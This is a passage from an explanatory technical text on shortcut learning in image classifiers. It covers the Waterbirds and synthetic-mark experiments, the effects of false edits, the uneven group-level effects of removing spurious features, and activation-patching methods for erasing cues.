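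The smaller losses also appeared where the rule predicts them. Covering the background lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy didn't collapse for any group as it did in the worked example, because the network could recognise most of the birds without either cue.

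Another prediction is that once training has covered the background, it no longer matters whether the background agrees with the label. This held closely for birds with a misleading watermark, where accuracy was 93.5% and 93.4% on the two kinds of background. When training covered the watermark instead, the corresponding accuracies were 86.2% and 85.8%.

Better-pretrained networks had higher worst-group accuracy under standard training but still used the shortcuts. Across six networks, this accuracy ranged from 54.7% for a small ResNet to 85.4% for the largest CLIP model. Covering both shortcuts raised it to between 97.1% and 99.4% for all six.

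Partial coverage helps much less when the core feature is weak. In Alavi's cat and dog pictures with four artificial marks, a network trained from scratch stayed near 0% accuracy on its worst group until training covered nearly all the marks. The best result was 22.1% with three marks covered, compared with 70.9% with all four. In groups where one mark agreed with the label and another was misleading, covering the first but not the second lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average.

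One of the simple rule's predictions failed in this experiment. Under the rule, covering a helpful mark should not change accuracy if training has already covered every misleading mark in the group, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average. The network had needed the helpful marks to classify some animals that it could not recognise from the animal alone. The rule does not account for this loss because it applies only to images whose core cue is right.

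The largest Whac-A-Mole effect came from a version with eight marks. After the network learned to ignore four of them, it still relied on the other four, and its accuracy on groups where only some of those were misleading fell from 89.7% to 47.3%.

A model can also barely use a shortcut at first. In one of Alavi's runs with four marks, changing a faint striped pattern moved the original network's score by only 0.08. After training covered the other three marks, the same change moved the score by 2.97. The network did come to rely more on the pattern, much as new background concepts entered the retrained bottleneck after people deleted the old ones. Someone inspecting the original model could have dismissed the pattern as harmless.

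Redundant shortcuts are also hard to detect by counting changed predictions. In the version with eight marks, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of predictions, because the others outweighed it. A search that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the score found all eight in every run. Redundancy may partly explain why no predictions changed when Sharma switched off single aircraft features, and why few changed when Muhumuza and Kalenzi ablated an attention head.

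### Edits that change the bird

An edit meant to replace the background can accidentally replace the bird too. If the image keeps its old label, training on it teaches the model that the core feature is unreliable. Alavi simulated such *false edits* by pasting a bird of the other class into some of the edited images without changing their labels.

When training covered only the background, making 5% of the edits false cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the 66.5% achieved without editing.

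The salience rule shows why a small share can do so much damage. If the core cue agrees with the label in a share p of images, and a share δ of the edits are false, the core cue will agree with the label in only

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

of the edited images. With p = 0.90, this is 0.90 − 0.80δ. If one uncovered shortcut remains and it agrees with the label in 85% of images, the core cue must stay above 85% to outweigh it, so the model tolerates only 6.25% false edits. With every shortcut covered, the core cue has nothing to outweigh and needs only to stay above 50%, which raises the tolerance to 50%.

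For the bird photographs, Alavi had predicted tolerances of 10% with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, but accuracy broke down at much lower levels. The formula assumed equally common classes, and waterbirds make up only about a fifth of the images. After seeing the failure, Alavi derived a correction for this imbalance, which gives 3% and 21% and fits the results better.

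Alavi's procedure, PEEL, can catch a faulty type of edit by inspecting 50 accepted edits of each type and discarding the type if too many are false. This check rejected the bird-swapping edit. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the check and 85.6% without it. The check made no errors in this test because the correct answers came from the way the images were made.

Edits from an image generator, by contrast, often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the true background type, depending on the dataset and the direction of the edit. With a mask protecting the object, the generator altered it in at most 0.3% of images. Worst-group accuracy on the two-shortcut birds reached 78.9%, about 19 points below the result with exact edits.

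### Uneven losses after removing a feature

Before UrbanCars existed, Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing one spurious feature can increase a model's weight on another. They studied linear regression with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training tends to produce the set with the smallest sum of squares.

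Suppose that in the only training example, one core feature and two spurious features all equal 1, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each feature. Removing one of the spurious features raises the other two weights to 1. A one-unit change in the remaining spurious feature then moves the prediction by 1 instead of 2/3, so reliance on the second shortcut grows, unlike in Alavi's logistic model.

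A spurious feature can also substitute for a core feature that never varied in the training data. Suppose the target is 2a + 2b, the spurious feature is a + 2b, and the only training example has a = 1 and b = 0. With the spurious feature, the smallest weights that fit this example are 1 on a and 1 on the spurious feature, which gives the correct rule, 2a + 2b. Without it, the model learns 2a and makes errors whenever b is not zero. If the spurious feature were a − 2b instead, using it would give 2a − 2b, and removing it would help. The effect of removal therefore varies between groups, and Khani and Liang prove that balancing the spurious feature against the target does not guarantee that removal will help.

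The effects were uneven in real images too. A small network was trained on 1,000 celebrity portraits to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick. One version also received an input indicating whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of portraits | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
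| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy rose by 26 points in one group and fell by 11 in another. The groups that lost accuracy were those in which earrings agreed with lipstick, as the salience rule would predict.

The losses can be serious for the people affected. Khani and Liang also removed words such as "gay" and "Chinese" from a detector of toxic comments. Among toxic comments, this narrowed the largest accuracy gap between identities from 70.1 points to 28.4. But accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing "gay" and rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments containing the word.

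In a further test with lipstick, the network had inputs for both earrings and hair colour. Removing the hair-colour input made it slightly more sensitive to earrings. Choosing the worst value of the earrings input for each portrait lowered accuracy by 15.4 points before the removal and 16.8 points after. Accuracy on people wearing earrings but no lipstick also fell, from 37.0% to 33.3%. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are far smaller than those on UrbanCars.

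Unlabelled data recovered most of the lost average accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more portraits, then trained a model without that input on those portraits and the original 1,000. The new model scored 83.2% on average and kept the gain for people wearing only earrings, at 58.7%. Accuracy on people wearing both rose only from 84.1% to 85.2%.

### From edited images to deleted concepts

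Alavi covered shortcuts by changing images and retraining the network. Only some of the conclusions apply to deleting a concept from a bottleneck, because deletion changes the model rather than the images.

The loss of support carries over to a linear label head by simple arithmetic. If the model classified an image correctly only because "lake" outweighed a misleading concept, deleting "lake" makes the classification wrong. Khani and Liang's experiments are close to this case because they removed an input and left the portraits unchanged. Their network may still have detected the earrings in the picture, much as a bottleneck's remaining scores can indicate a deleted background.

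The guarantee about the worst group does not carry over. Deleting background concepts without retraining lowered worst-group accuracy in Bénard and colleagues' experiments and, on average, when the students edited Enouen and Galhotra's post-hoc CBM. Both cases break Alavi's assumptions. The theory assumes that opposite backgrounds support opposite classes equally strongly, so deleting the background favours neither class. But a concept such as "harbor" may support only waterbirds, in which case deleting it pushes predictions towards landbirds. Deletion can also remove information about the bird, which an exact edit would not.

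No one has tested whether concept edits tolerate errors the way Alavi found for false edits. The nearest equivalent errors would be a reviewer marking a core concept as spurious, or an erasure removing part of the core feature. Either would make the core feature less salient and could lead the model to rely on a remaining shortcut, but the size of the effect would depend on the model. A direct test would train a bottleneck on the birds with two shortcuts, delete the concepts for one of them, and report results for all four groups before and after retraining. It should also check whether the deleted shortcut has moved to another direction, as the background did in Fel's experiments, since that would look different from the model switching to the second shortcut.

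Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, come closer to such a test by editing a network's internal activations on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and other datasets. They pair each image with a version that lacks one cue. At a chosen layer, they take the activations at the cue's position and replace them with those from the paired image. They then measure how much of the cue's effect this removes:

W = (original score − score after the replacement) / (original score − score for the image without the cue)

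If removing a cow from the image lowers the score for "country car" from 8 to 5, and replacing the cow's activations at some layer lowers it to 5.3, then W is 0.9. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 7.7, W is 0.1.

Wang and Lu found that the cue's trace first spreads beyond its original position while W stays high. Deeper in the network, W drops and stays low, so replacing the activations where the cue first appeared no longer undoes its effect. Removing a shortcut from the activations can therefore fail if it is done too late in the network, even when removing it from the image works. Their method, *Evidence Reset*, trains a small module to choose a layer before this point and reconstruct the activations as they would be without the cue. The method needs a mask showing where the cue is.

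The result concerns edits to one part of a layer. Switching off a sparse autoencoder feature everywhere in the image, or projecting a direction out of all positions, could still remove a cue that has spread, but only if the network still represents the cue with the same feature or direction in its new positions.
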